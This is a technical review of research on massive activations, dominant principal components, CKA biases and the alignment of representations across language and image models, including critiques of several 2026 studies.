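Massive activations are very large values at a few coordinates and token positions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) attribute them to early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and describe them as how models implement attention sinks.

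A sink can form before the abrupt jump to extreme activations. In Qwen3, Yang and Song found that sinks formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, while the jump came at layer 6 in both groups.

Yang and Song also tested whether the distribution of variance among the components affects sinks. In the table of token activations for one prompt, they changed how much variance lay along each principal axis while keeping the axes and the total variance fixed. They made this edit after a layer had computed its attention, so it could affect only later layers. Compared with random edits of the same size, it weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The distribution of variance therefore affects sinks.

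### PC1 in ten language models

Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share in ten language models, with each row holding the middle-layer activation for one token from a Wikipedia article. The share ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It was between 93% and 97% in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and three of the four Pythia models. PC1 mostly reflects the length of the activation vector. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the absolute correlation between PC1 scores and this length is above 0.999.

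The component was followed through the 12 layers of Pythia-160M to find where it comes from, and the results were compared with those from three untrained copies given the same text.

| Point in the network | PC1 share, trained | PC1 share, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the first layer | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
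| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalization | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The untrained copies have the same architecture but no dominant component, so the component must develop during training. The architecture may still make it more likely to develop, for instance because attention weights have to sum to 1, but this comparison can't test that.

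PC1's share drops at the end because normalization rescales every token's activation to roughly the same size, so 1% of the tokens can then contribute only about 1% of the variance. A study of "the final layer" could therefore report a PC1 share of 64% or 6%, depending on whether it uses activations from before or after normalization.

### Dropping the first token

If the extreme activations all occur at the first token, excluding that token should remove the component. Delisle and Tan reran PCA without the first token and found that this removed the component in some models but not others.

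| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first position excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Other counts in the study help explain the difference. In a similar sample of text, about 1.3% of tokens were first tokens. Tokens with very large activations made up 1.4% in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. Nearly all of GPT-2's could therefore be first tokens, but some of those in the other two models must come later in the text. For Qwen, roughly 0.6% of the tokens would be enough to keep PC1 at 99.7%.

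Gemma's result probably comes from how the software stores text. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, adds a marker at the start of every text. Excluding these markers reduces PC1's share to 14.9%, so many of them can't have been at the position that the first test excluded. Padding placed before shorter texts would move their markers to later positions.

Without the marker, Gemma's PC1 explains only 8.8% of the variance, even with every token included. Llama's explains 98.2%, and excluding the first position lowers this only to 91.3%, compared with 2.9% when the marker is present. Whether excluding the first token works can therefore depend on a tokenizer setting that few studies report.

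Excluding activations by size is more reliable. In Qwen3-8B, excluding the largest 0.8% of activations cuts PC1's share of the variance at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. If those activations are all similar to one another, then by the two-group formula they lie about 200 times as far from the average ordinary activation as a typical ordinary one does. At that layer, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size all exclude the same share of activations. But at layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median excludes almost nothing and leaves PC1's share at 75%, while the two lower cutoffs reduce it to 8%.

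### What the component does in the model

PC1 could be this large because it contains important information about the text. Delisle and Tan tested this by replacing every token's PC1 score at the middle layer, first with the average score and then with the average for tokens at the same position. The table gives the models' next-token prediction loss (lower is better).

| Model | Unedited | Overall average | Average for the position | Random direction, overall average |
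|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

Removing the leading component clearly worsens the predictions of GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, but replacing it with its average at each token position restores almost all of their performance. In Qwen and Pythia, these averages restore only part of the performance, presumably because some extreme activations occur at positions that vary from one text to the next.

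Some models depend on the component well before the middle layer. When the researchers removed this direction from the output of Llama's layer 1 feed-forward block, the loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91, equivalent to going from a choice among 13 equally likely tokens to a choice among 55,000. Removing a random direction had no effect. Restoring the original PC1 scores at the middle layer hardly helped, so the damage must occur in the layers between. Similar removals in GPT-2 and the Gemma models changed the loss very little.

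Probe results also suggest that PC1 contains little of the information needed to classify text. On four text-classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics, a probe on Llama's activations averages 86.4% accuracy with or without PC1. A probe on PC1 alone averages 38.4%, which is close to guessing. Across eight models, removing PC1 changes the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

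The closest property to question difficulty that Delisle and Tan tested is the entropy of the next-token prediction, which measures the model's uncertainty. PC1 explains 2% to 6% of the variance in entropy, while the rest of the activation explains 60% to 78%. Difficulty would probably behave similarly, so a probe could read it from the activation but PC1 over tokens would barely reflect it.

### The dominance factor

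A dominant PC1 also makes "variance explained" misleading. The study mainly examines sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often judge these networks by the fraction of variance they fail to reconstruct.

Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance, $E_1$ the fraction of variance along PC1 that the reconstruction misses, and $E_{\text{rest}}$ the fraction it misses in all other directions. The total is the weighted average

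$$E=w\,E_1+(1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}.$$

Autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so $E_1$ is close to 0 and

$$\frac{E_{\text{rest}}}{E}\approx\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

Delisle and Tan call this ratio the dominance factor, and their measurements agree with the formula to within 0.2%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. Its autoencoders appear to explain 99.96% of the total variance, but the 0.037% they miss amounts to 33% of the variance outside PC1 (0.037% × 890). In Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 is weakest, the factor is 3.3.

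The same arithmetic applies to PCA. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 and the next 64 components together explain about 98% of the total variance, but those 64 components explain only 31% of the variance outside PC1.

A component that looks negligible may still be prominent in the variance that PC1 leaves unexplained. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, PC2 has only 0.69% of the total variance, and few researchers would interpret a component that small. But PC1 leaves just 7.6% of the variance, and PC2 has 9% of that remainder, about twice the share of PC1 in the untrained copies. A component that follows task difficulty could easily go unnoticed in the same way.

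### Removing PC1

The obvious remedy is to subtract PC1 from every activation before further analysis. Delisle and Tan did this before training their autoencoders, then added PC1 back to the reconstructions. They wanted more consistent results, because two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different seeds often reconstruct PC1 from different dictionary directions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 directions that mattered most for the model's predictions had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of a random 50.

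In the models with this problem, almost all of the inconsistency came from PC1. Subtracting it raised the share of top directions with a counterpart from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The two Gemma models started at 87% and 92% and changed little. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the share from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 components left it between 74% and 90%.

When the extreme tokens are easy to identify, excluding them is safer than subtracting PC1. In the numerical example where difficulty lies on the same coordinate as the extreme values, subtracting PC1 would also remove the difficulty signal, while excluding the extreme 1% of rows would keep it for the other 99%.

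### From tokens to questions

These figures come from tables with one row per token, while a study of difficulty usually has one row per question. Using only the activation at a question's last token avoids the massive activations at the first token, but averaging over the whole prompt includes them, and their effect is easy to miss.

Suppose the first token of every question has the same extreme value of 1,000 on one coordinate. This value contributes $1{,}000/50=20$ to the average over a 50-token question and 10 to the average over a 100-token question. If half of the questions have each length, the variance along that coordinate is 25. Suppose tokens also vary independently on 1,000 other coordinates, with variance 1 on each. Averaging over tokens reduces the total variance on these coordinates to about 15. PC1 then explains 63% of the variance and separates short questions from long ones,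 although the extreme value is identical in all of them.

A researcher could mistake a component like this for evidence that the model represents length or difficulty. The component would probably recur in every model with a massive activation at the first token. Leaving that token out of the average removes the component.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark study and Lu and colleagues' study of roles avoid this particular problem because neither uses activations from the prompt, but extreme activations at other positions could still affect their tables.

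### One component through many layers of an image network

In some image networks, a few extreme rows determine PC1 in much the same way, except that each row is a whole image and the extreme images differ between seeds. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many depths and widths, mainly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They computed CKA between every pair of layers within each network.

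Small networks showed the checkered pattern that shortcuts produce. In the deepest and widest networks, a long run of consecutive layers instead had nearly identical activations according to CKA, a pattern the researchers called "block structure". PC1 explained most of the variance in these layers, and the images' PC1 scores stayed nearly the same from one layer to the next. As PC1's share of the variance approaches 100% in two layers, their CKA approaches the squared correlation between their PC1 scores. Removing PC1 from the activations almost eliminated the block structure.

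Block structure depends on a network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues used less data, they found it even in narrower networks that had shown none with the full dataset. It also appeared in networks without shortcuts, so shortcuts aren't necessary for it. The layers in a block seem to contribute little. Probes for the image's class hardly improved from one of these layers to the next, and deleting layers from the middle part of the network barely reduced accuracy.

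Every seed of a large network produced a block, but the activations inside the blocks differed greatly between seeds. Layers outside the blocks were more alike. This was puzzling, because one would normally expect a component that explains most of the variance in every copy to represent something important about the images.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the block structure to a small number of images. Most images had small PC1 scores, but a few, which the paper calls dominant datapoints, had scores orders of magnitude above the median. In one 164-layer ResNet, the dominant images all had blue backgrounds, while in a copy trained from another seed they had white backgrounds.

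To check that the color was responsible, the researchers filled an entire dominant image with the color of its top-left pixel. In the first network, the resulting blue image produced larger activations than the original photograph, while a plain white image produced much smaller ones. The second network showed the opposite pattern. Excluding the 10% of images with the largest PC1 scores eliminated the block in all three copies they examined, and in one copy excluding 1% was enough.

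Two similar networks can have a very low CKA if a few images dominate PC1 in each. Suppose 5% of the images dominate PC1 in each network, with no overlap between the two sets. The correlation between the PC1 scores is then −0.05, and if PC1 has nearly all the variance, CKA is about 0.003. Even if the networks treated the other 90% of the images identically, CKA could stay almost as low.

The block appears early in training. In a 110-layer network trained for 300 passes through the data, some of the structure was visible after the first pass and the pattern changed little after the twentieth, but the set of dominant images kept changing until much later.

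The component isn't necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective whenever PC1 explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. The penalty eliminated the block without reducing accuracy, and it slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Randomly changing the colors of the training images or starting from a network already trained on other data also reduced the block. Methods that weakened PC1 generally made separately trained copies more similar to each other. Network size and the amount of data largely determine whether the component appears, and the seed determines which images it singles out, but the training method can prevent it.

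This result is compatible with the damage that removing PC1 causes in Llama and Qwen. The image networks learned to work without a dominant component, whereas the language models lost one that their later layers already relied on. Nguyen and colleagues also studied only large networks trained on fairly small datasets, and left language models to future work.

### Giving extreme activations another place

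Later work on image transformers tests the architecture's role more directly. DINOv2, an image transformer trained without labels, divides each image into a grid of patches and treats each patch as a token. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounts for 96.2% of the variance in its patch activations, and that the largest activation is 57 times the median size. According to earlier research they cite, such models reuse background patches for internal computation, and the very large activations occur in those patches.

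Registers are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image and give the model somewhere else to store these intermediate results. In a version of DINOv2 trained with four registers, PC1 explains only 4.0% of the variance in the patch activations. That version was trained separately, so other differences could have contributed to the low share.

A second test avoids this problem by leaving the original model's weights unchanged. Delisle and Tan added one register to the trained model and redirected the output of 50 neurons from the patches to that register, using a method from earlier research. PC1's share again fell to 4.0%. Redirecting only two neurons reduced the share to 75.7%. This is strong evidence that the extreme activations cause the dominant component, because the test changes little except where they are stored.

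However, the extreme values have moved to the register, which the PCA excludes. The result therefore resembles excluding the first token in Llama, and it doesn't show that the model no longer needs such activations. Testing whether the model needs them because attention weights must sum to 1 requires changing attention itself, for example by adding a gate that lets each head switch off its output.

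## Sixteen language models compared on easy and hard problems

Difficulty could affect how closely two models' activations agree, as well as where a question lies along a component. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured this agreement separately for easy and hard problems. They also compared trained models with untrained ones to see how much of the agreement comes from architecture. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead of PCA, but CKA mostly reflects the leading components, so their results are still relevant to what those components represent.

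The study tests the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of data represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, because they all learn about the same reality. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a growing body of research that has found such similarities. Usama and Chang found that models agree most on the problems they cannot solve, whereas the hypothesis might lead one to expect the most agreement on problems they can solve.

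### Design and results

Fourteen instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene). Usama and Chang classed the 201 problems solved by 0 to 4 models as hard and the 224 solved by 10 to 14 as easy.

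They recorded activations at the last input token, before the model wrote anything, and averaged CKA over all 91 pairs of models. They later added two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard and easy problems, all benchmarks | 0.897 and 0.830 |
| Hard and easy problems, GSM8K only | 0.76 and 0.89 |
| Hard and easy problems, with the two larger models | 0.901 and 0.839 |
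| Layers before and after the "decision" | 0.875 and 0.274 |
| Untrained and trained models | 0.864 and 0.612 |

Usama and Chang call the first result a difficulty inversion. They conclude that models encode their input in similar ways but reason about it differently, and that much of the similarity comes from architecture rather than learning.

They also describe the inversion as constant across three orders of magnitude in model size, although 72 billion parameters is only 48 times 1.5 billion. If the average that includes the larger models covers all 16, 91 of its 120 pairs are the original ones, so the gap could hardly have changed much.

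### The mix of benchmarks in each bin

The gap between hard and easy problems is 0.110 on ARC-Challenge, 0.084 on TruthfulQA, 0.007 on HellaSwag and −0.122 on GSM8K. These four gaps average about 0.02, less than a third of the 0.067 gap when all benchmarks are pooled. Part of the pooled gap may therefore come from the hard and easy bins containing different mixes of benchmarks.

Suppose two models both separate math problems from the rest along one shared component. Each problem has the same score on it in both models, and the means of the two groups are 4 units apart. Each model also has a private component with variance 1. If half of the problems in a bin are math problems, the shared component has variance $0.5\times0.5\times4^2=4$, and CKA is $4^2/(4^2+1^2)\approx0.94$. If only 10% are math problems, the variance falls to 1.44 and CKA to 0.67, even though each problem produces the same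 activations as before.

Usama and Chang do not report how many problems each benchmark contributes to each bin. Using equal numbers from each benchmark, or centering each benchmark separately, would remove this effect.

They attribute the reversal on GSM8K to the small number of correct methods for arithmetic, which forces successful models to compute in similar ways. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs independent testing. If it is right, the same reversal should appear on other tasks with few valid methods, such as formal logic.

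The inversion also appears in four base models, so instruction tuning can't be its only source. CKA is 0.962 for problems that none of the base models solve, and falls to 0.961, 0.904, 0.860 and 0.827 for problems that one, two, three and four of them solve. The first and last values differ by 0.135, but Usama and Chang give the gap as 0.117. They probably compared groups of bins, since the average for the two hardest bins is 0.118 higher than the average for the two easiest.

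The conclusion that the effect is stronger in base models rests on comparing 0.117, from four base models, with 0.067, from 14 models and a different definition of "hard". The 14 include the instruction-tuned versions of the same four models, and repeating the analysis on only those four versions would be a fairer comparison.

### One component could produce the whole gap

A small change in PC1's share of the variance can also produce a gap of this size. Suppose two models have identical PC1 scores and nothing else in common. On easy problems, PC1 has 20% of the variance in each model and 80 other components have 1% each, so

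$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{0.20^2}{0.20^2+80\times0.01^2}\approx0.83.$$

On hard problems, PC1 explains 25% of the variance and 75 other components explain 1% each, which gives 0.89. These values almost exactly match the reported ones, yet the models share a single component in both cases. That component could be prompt length or format.

In the image networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, removing PC1 almost eliminated the high CKA between layers. Usama and Chang did not try removing it. Using the last input token avoids the massive activations at the first token, but PC1 can still dominate for other reasons.

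Two other measures depend less on PC1. The first, nearest-neighbor overlap, takes the $k$ problems whose activations are closest to a given problem's in each of two models, and measures the share that the models have in common. This overlap is 0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones. The second, SVCCA, is the unweighted average of the canonical correlations between two models' leading components. It is 0.847 for hard problems and 0.793 for easy ones.

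Both results suggest that the inversion involves more than PC1. However, SVCCA gives high values by chance when it keeps many components relative to the number of problems, and Usama and Chang do not state how many they kept. The mix of benchmarks could also affect both measures.

### Diffuse attention as an explanation

Usama and Chang explain the inversion by how widely a model spreads its attention. If a head gives weight $a_j$ to token $j$, its attention entropy is

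$$H=-\sum_j a_j\log a_j.$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 when one token gets all the weight and $\log L$ when $L$ tokens share it equally. The proposed explanation is that attention is more diffuse on hard problems, so each head computes something close to a plain average of the input. Such an average depends less on what a particular model has learned, which would make different models' activations more alike.

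Difficulty is coded as the number of models that solve a problem, so a high value means an easy problem. In six models, with 200 problems each, the correlation between attention entropy and this number is between −0.41 and −0.48. Attention therefore tends to be more diffuse on harder problems, which fits the explanation. The average correlation of −0.43 means that entropy accounts for about 18% of the variation in the number of models that solve a problem.

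Prompt length could explain some of the correlation. Longer prompts will tend to have higher entropy, because the maximum rises from 3.9 for a 50-token prompt to 5.3 for a 200-token prompt, and the four benchmarks differ in length. Usama and Chang mention no control for length or benchmark. Dividing each entropy by its maximum, $\log L$, would be a simple first check.

The GSM8K results are harder to explain this way. If diffuse attention makes activations similar, hard math problems should also have a high CKA, but theirs is only 0.76. The limited number of correct methods may explain the high CKA on easy math problems, but it doesn't explain the low CKA on hard ones.

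Usama and Chang acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Researchers could test the mechanism by shrinking the attention scores on easy problems, which makes attention more diffuse, and checking whether CKA rises.

### Which layers the averages cover

The "decision" in the table is the layer at which a linear probe first predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. A probe can do this well before the model settles on an answer, by detecting that a problem comes from an easy benchmark. Usama and Chang call the drop from 0.875 to 0.274 a "generation gap", but both values come from the last input token, so neither describes activations while the model writes its answer.

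The drop also conflicts with another of the paper's figures, which gives an average CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones. Both results could be right only if most of the deep layers come before the decision.

It is also unclear which layers the 0.612 for trained models covers. An average over all layers would give 0.612 if 56% of them came before the decision, but Usama and Chang do not say whether they computed it that way. The trained models' 0.944 in the middle layers is higher than the 0.864 for untrained models, so the claim that untrained models are more similar may depend on including late layers.

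The embedding layer, which comes before any attention, has a CKA of 0.000. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' different vocabularies, but the ordinary estimate of CKA is well above zero even for unrelated high-dimensional activations. A more likely explanation is that every prompt ends in the same token, as chat formats usually ensure. The embeddings at that position would then be the same for every problem, and centering would leave only zeros.

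Usama and Chang also tested whether a correctness probe trained on one model works on another. The transferred probe was right 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would achieve 62.9%. Because the models differ in width, this test requires an alignment map, which the paper doesn't describe.

### Correcting CKA for chance agreement

The comparison with untrained models also depends on how the researchers estimate CKA. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for the ordinary CKA of two unrelated tables of noise. With $n$ items and widths $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is

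$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_1+n+1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{p_2+n+1}}.$$

For 800 problems, this gives a chance value of 0.72 if both widths are 2,048 and 0.84 if both are 4,096. These widths are typical for models of this size. For 200 problems, the chance values are 0.91 and 0.95. For the five problems that all 14 models solved, the chance value is above 0.99, so the reported CKA of 0.912 for that group means very little.

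The corrected estimate removes this inflation by setting the diagonal of each item-by-item matrix to zero and adjusting the centering.

Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing two image networks with recordings of people's brain activity as they viewed the same images. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images barely changed ordinary CKA. Corrected CKA fell to about zero for shuffled and random data but remained positive for the correctly ordered recordings, mainly in early visual areas.

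Trained models are less affected by this inflation than the formula suggests, because their activations don't vary equally in all directions. For normally distributed activations with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the width in the formula becomes an effective number of dimensions,

$$D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

With 20% of the variance on PC1 and 1% on each of 80 other components, $D$ is only about 21, and the chance value for 800 problems is 0.03. An untrained model that spread its variance evenly over 2,000 dimensions would have a chance value of 0.71. Delisle and Tan followed a small language model layer by layer and found that the trained version had far more of its variance on PC1 than untrained copies had, although the rows in their analysis were tokens rather than problems. Ordinary CKA may therefore overstate the similarity of untrained models much more than that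 of trained ones.

This bias affects the gap between hard and easy problems less. The two bins have similar sizes, 201 and 224, so even pure noise at a width of 2,048 would produce a gap of only about 0.01. The bias could be larger if the effective number of dimensions differs between the bins.

### Untrained models under corrected measures

With the corrected estimate, trained models are more similar to each other than untrained ones are. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared seven language models on 200 TruthfulQA questions, also at the last token. Corrected CKA averaged 0.69 for the trained models and 0.46 for the same models with all weights randomized. They conclude that neither the bias nor the architecture alone can explain the similarity of trained models.

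This is good evidence against the ordering that Usama and Chang report, although the models differ and the questions come from only one of the four benchmarks. Rerunning the original comparison with corrected CKA would show how much of the difference comes from the estimate.

The correction doesn't resolve everything, because Usama and Chang found the same ordering with nearest neighbors, where the overlap was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. Two unrelated models of any width would share an average of $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbors. For $k=5$ and 800 problems, that is about 0.006, so chance agreement can't explain an overlap of 0.592.

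Shared wording may explain it. Attention in an untrained model is usually close to uniform, so the activation at the last token is roughly a random projection of the average of all the tokens. Prompts that share many words then have similar activations in any untrained model, and this similarity would come from the text as much as from the architecture.

A smaller study fits this explanation. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, which has a different attention design, on pairs of related concepts that share little wording. In the middle layers, the neighbor overlap was 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and only 0.05 to 0.06 for untrained versions.

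Ordinary CKA in the same study gave the opposite ordering, with 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained models and 0.81 to 0.82 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. Small-sample bias probably contributes too, because the lists contain at most 48 concepts, and 48 unrelated items at a width of 768 would have a CKA of about 0.94. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

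Comparing the models with a table of word counts could test this explanation further. If untrained models are about as similar to the word counts as they are to each other, little more than the text and some form of averaging is needed to explain their similarity.

### Calibration and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Shuffling can provide a baseline for any similarity score, including those with no formula for the bias. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeatedly shuffle the items in one model and recompute the score. They take the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold $\tau$ and rescale the original score $s$:

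$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A calibrated score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 still means perfect agreement. Calibration could reverse the ordering: with invented thresholds of 0.84 for untrained models and 0.10 for trained ones, the untrained score of 0.864 would become 0.15 and the trained score of 0.612 would become 0.57.

The shuffling has to stay within groups in the data, as Gröger and colleagues point out. Shuffling all 800 problems across the four benchmarks would destroy the match between benchmarks as well as between individual problems, so two models could beat the threshold just because both distinguish math problems from everyday scenes. Shuffling only within each benchmark tests whether the models agree about individual problems.

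Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Part of the original trend arose because larger models are wider and have more layers. Researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favors models with more layers.

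The correlation for nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. The researchers therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement.

The evidence for convergence in CKA was already weak. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues as finding "a very weak trend" with CKA, even among models of the same kind. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the trend in calibrated CKA keeps its sign at middle depth and in the last layer, and describes overall convergence as still an open question.

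Two models can have the same nearest neighbors for each problem without sharing a PC1. They can group the same problems together but arrange the groups differently, and that arrangement often determines the leading components.

### What PCA within each difficulty bin would add

Splitting the problems into easy and hard bins removes most of the variation in difficulty. The number of solvers has a variance of 11.7 over all 800 problems, but only 1.8 within the hard bin and 1.3 within the easy one. The difficulty inversion therefore doesn't show whether any component follows difficulty. Such a component should be much easier to find in a PCA of all the problems.

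PCA within each difficulty bin would help explain why CKA differs between easy and hard problems. For each model, researchers could report PC1's share of the variance and test whether PC1 scores vary with benchmark, prompt length or the remaining differences in difficulty. They could then correlate the scores between models and recompute CKA without PC1. If the gap in CKA disappeared, PC1 would be responsible for it; otherwise, the later components would also be more similar across models on hard problems.

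Variance may well be distributed differently between the bins. Masoomi and colleagues used component counts to separate easy from hard math problems after the first 20% of a solution, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.95, but these counts describe tokens within one solution rather than many problems.

Such a test should keep the mix of benchmarks the same in both bins. It should also report each layer separately, because the inversion is absent in early layers and largest near the end of the network, where it reaches 0.189.

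## Matching components between separately trained models

Two networks can compute the same function and have completely different axes. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$. If a rotation $R$ turns every activation into $Rh$, and the layer uses $WR^\top$ in place of $W$, the result is

$$(WR^\top)(Rh)=Wh,$$

exactly as before. Rotating the matrices that produce the activations completes the change, and the network now has different weights but identical outputs. Training depends only on the outputs, so two runs have little reason to end up with the same rotation, and the seed largely determines which one each run gets. Some normalization steps treat coordinates individually, which makes the symmetry inexact in real transformers, but a lot of freedom remains.

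A PC1 axis from one run has no meaning in another run's coordinates. Researchers can compare the runs' PC1 scores on shared items, which needs no alignment, or fit an alignment map and use it to move the axis into the other run's coordinates.

### Nine copies of Pythia-70m

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m that differ only in seed. Pythia-70m is a language model with six layers and activations of width 512. McCann trained sparse autoencoders on the copies; these reconstruct activations from a learned dictionary of directions. The dictionaries looked nearly identical. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the directions had a counterpart in another copy with a cosine above 0.5, and the cosine between a direction and its best match averaged 0.91 to 0.93.

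The autoencoders nevertheless failed when applied directly to another copy. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. With an autoencoder from the first copy, the average explained variance over the other copies ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from layer 2 onwards. Fitting one rotation for each pair of copies at each layer raised the average to between 0.85 and 0.99.

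McCann concludes that the copies' coordinates differ by a uniformly random rotation. The distance of a rotation from the identity is

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F=\sqrt{2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)},$$

where $d$ is the width and $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation with $d=512$ it is about 32, and the fitted rotations averaged 31.99. Their eigenvalues were also indistinguishable from those of random rotations. However, moving every coordinate one place along gives a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spaced eigenvalues, and there is nothing random about that. The fitted rotations aren't close to any reordering of coordinates, so this particular alternative is out, but the tests can't exclude every structured rotation. They do show that the original coordinates are useless for comparing axes.

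A random rotation also doesn't fit well with the similar dictionaries. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 4,096 unrelated ones has a cosine of about 0.16, so rotated copies of the same features should not match with a cosine of 0.91. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random dictionary and many of its directions hardly moved during training. Retraining them from different starting dictionaries would test this.

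The recovery after rotation may also require only that the rotation match the high-variance directions. In a much smaller model that McCann studied in the same way, autoencoders scored 0.94 to 0.98 when reconstructing random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, close to the 0.98 to 0.99 they scored on rotated activations. This is a particular concern for Pythia because PC1 alone explains most of the variance in the larger Pythia models that Delisle and Tan studied.

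Comparing individual dictionary features is a stricter test. Across tokens, the average correlation between a feature's values in two copies of Pythia-70m rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Rotation still leaves much of the difference between the copies unexplained.

McCann also built three steering vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to the other copies. They altered those copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they altered the original copy's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure used, KL divergence, is never negative, so it can't show whether an effect has reversed. The vectors may have pushed the other copies into unusual states. McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another model but reports no steering results with rotated vectors.

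These models are small and share an architecture and training data, which should make alignment relatively easy. McCann leaves replication in models with 10 billion or more parameters to future work.

### Fitting a rotation

The rotations come from a method called orthogonal Procrustes. Let $A$ and $B$ be two models' centered activations on the same items, with one row per item. The method finds

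$$R=\underset{R^\top R=I}{\arg\min}\;\lVert AR-B\rVert_F .$$

The solution is $R=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $A^\top B$. If the models differ in width, one can pad the narrower table with columns of zeros.

Procrustes alignment is the most restrictive of the common alignment maps because it uses a rotation. A rotation preserves every distance and angle between items, so it can't stretch a weak signal to match a strong one. But high-variance directions dominate the fit. If difficulty lies along a direction with 1% of the variance, a mismatch there adds little to the total error, so the total error can be low even when difficulty is badly aligned.

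With $n$ items, $A^\top B$ has rank at most $n-1$. Thus 300 questions determine how the rotation maps at most 299 directions, and in a model of width 4,096 the mapping of the other 3,797 is arbitrary. Determining the whole rotation requires at least one more item than there are coordinates, and considerably more if the activations are noisy. With fewer items, researchers can run PCA in each model first and rotate only the leading scores.

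Even a rotation can make unrelated data appear to match. Two unrelated tables of random numbers with 100 rows and 10,000 columns have a CKA of about 0.99 because they have far more columns than rows. For the same reason, a rotation can align the rows of one table almost perfectly with those of the other, giving a correlation above 0.99 between their matching entries.

On new items, the same rotation has an explained variance of about −1. Its predictions are unrelated to the true values, and a rotation can't shrink them towards the average, so the squared error is the sum of the two variances. An explained variance of 0 on new items is therefore better than chance for a rotation.

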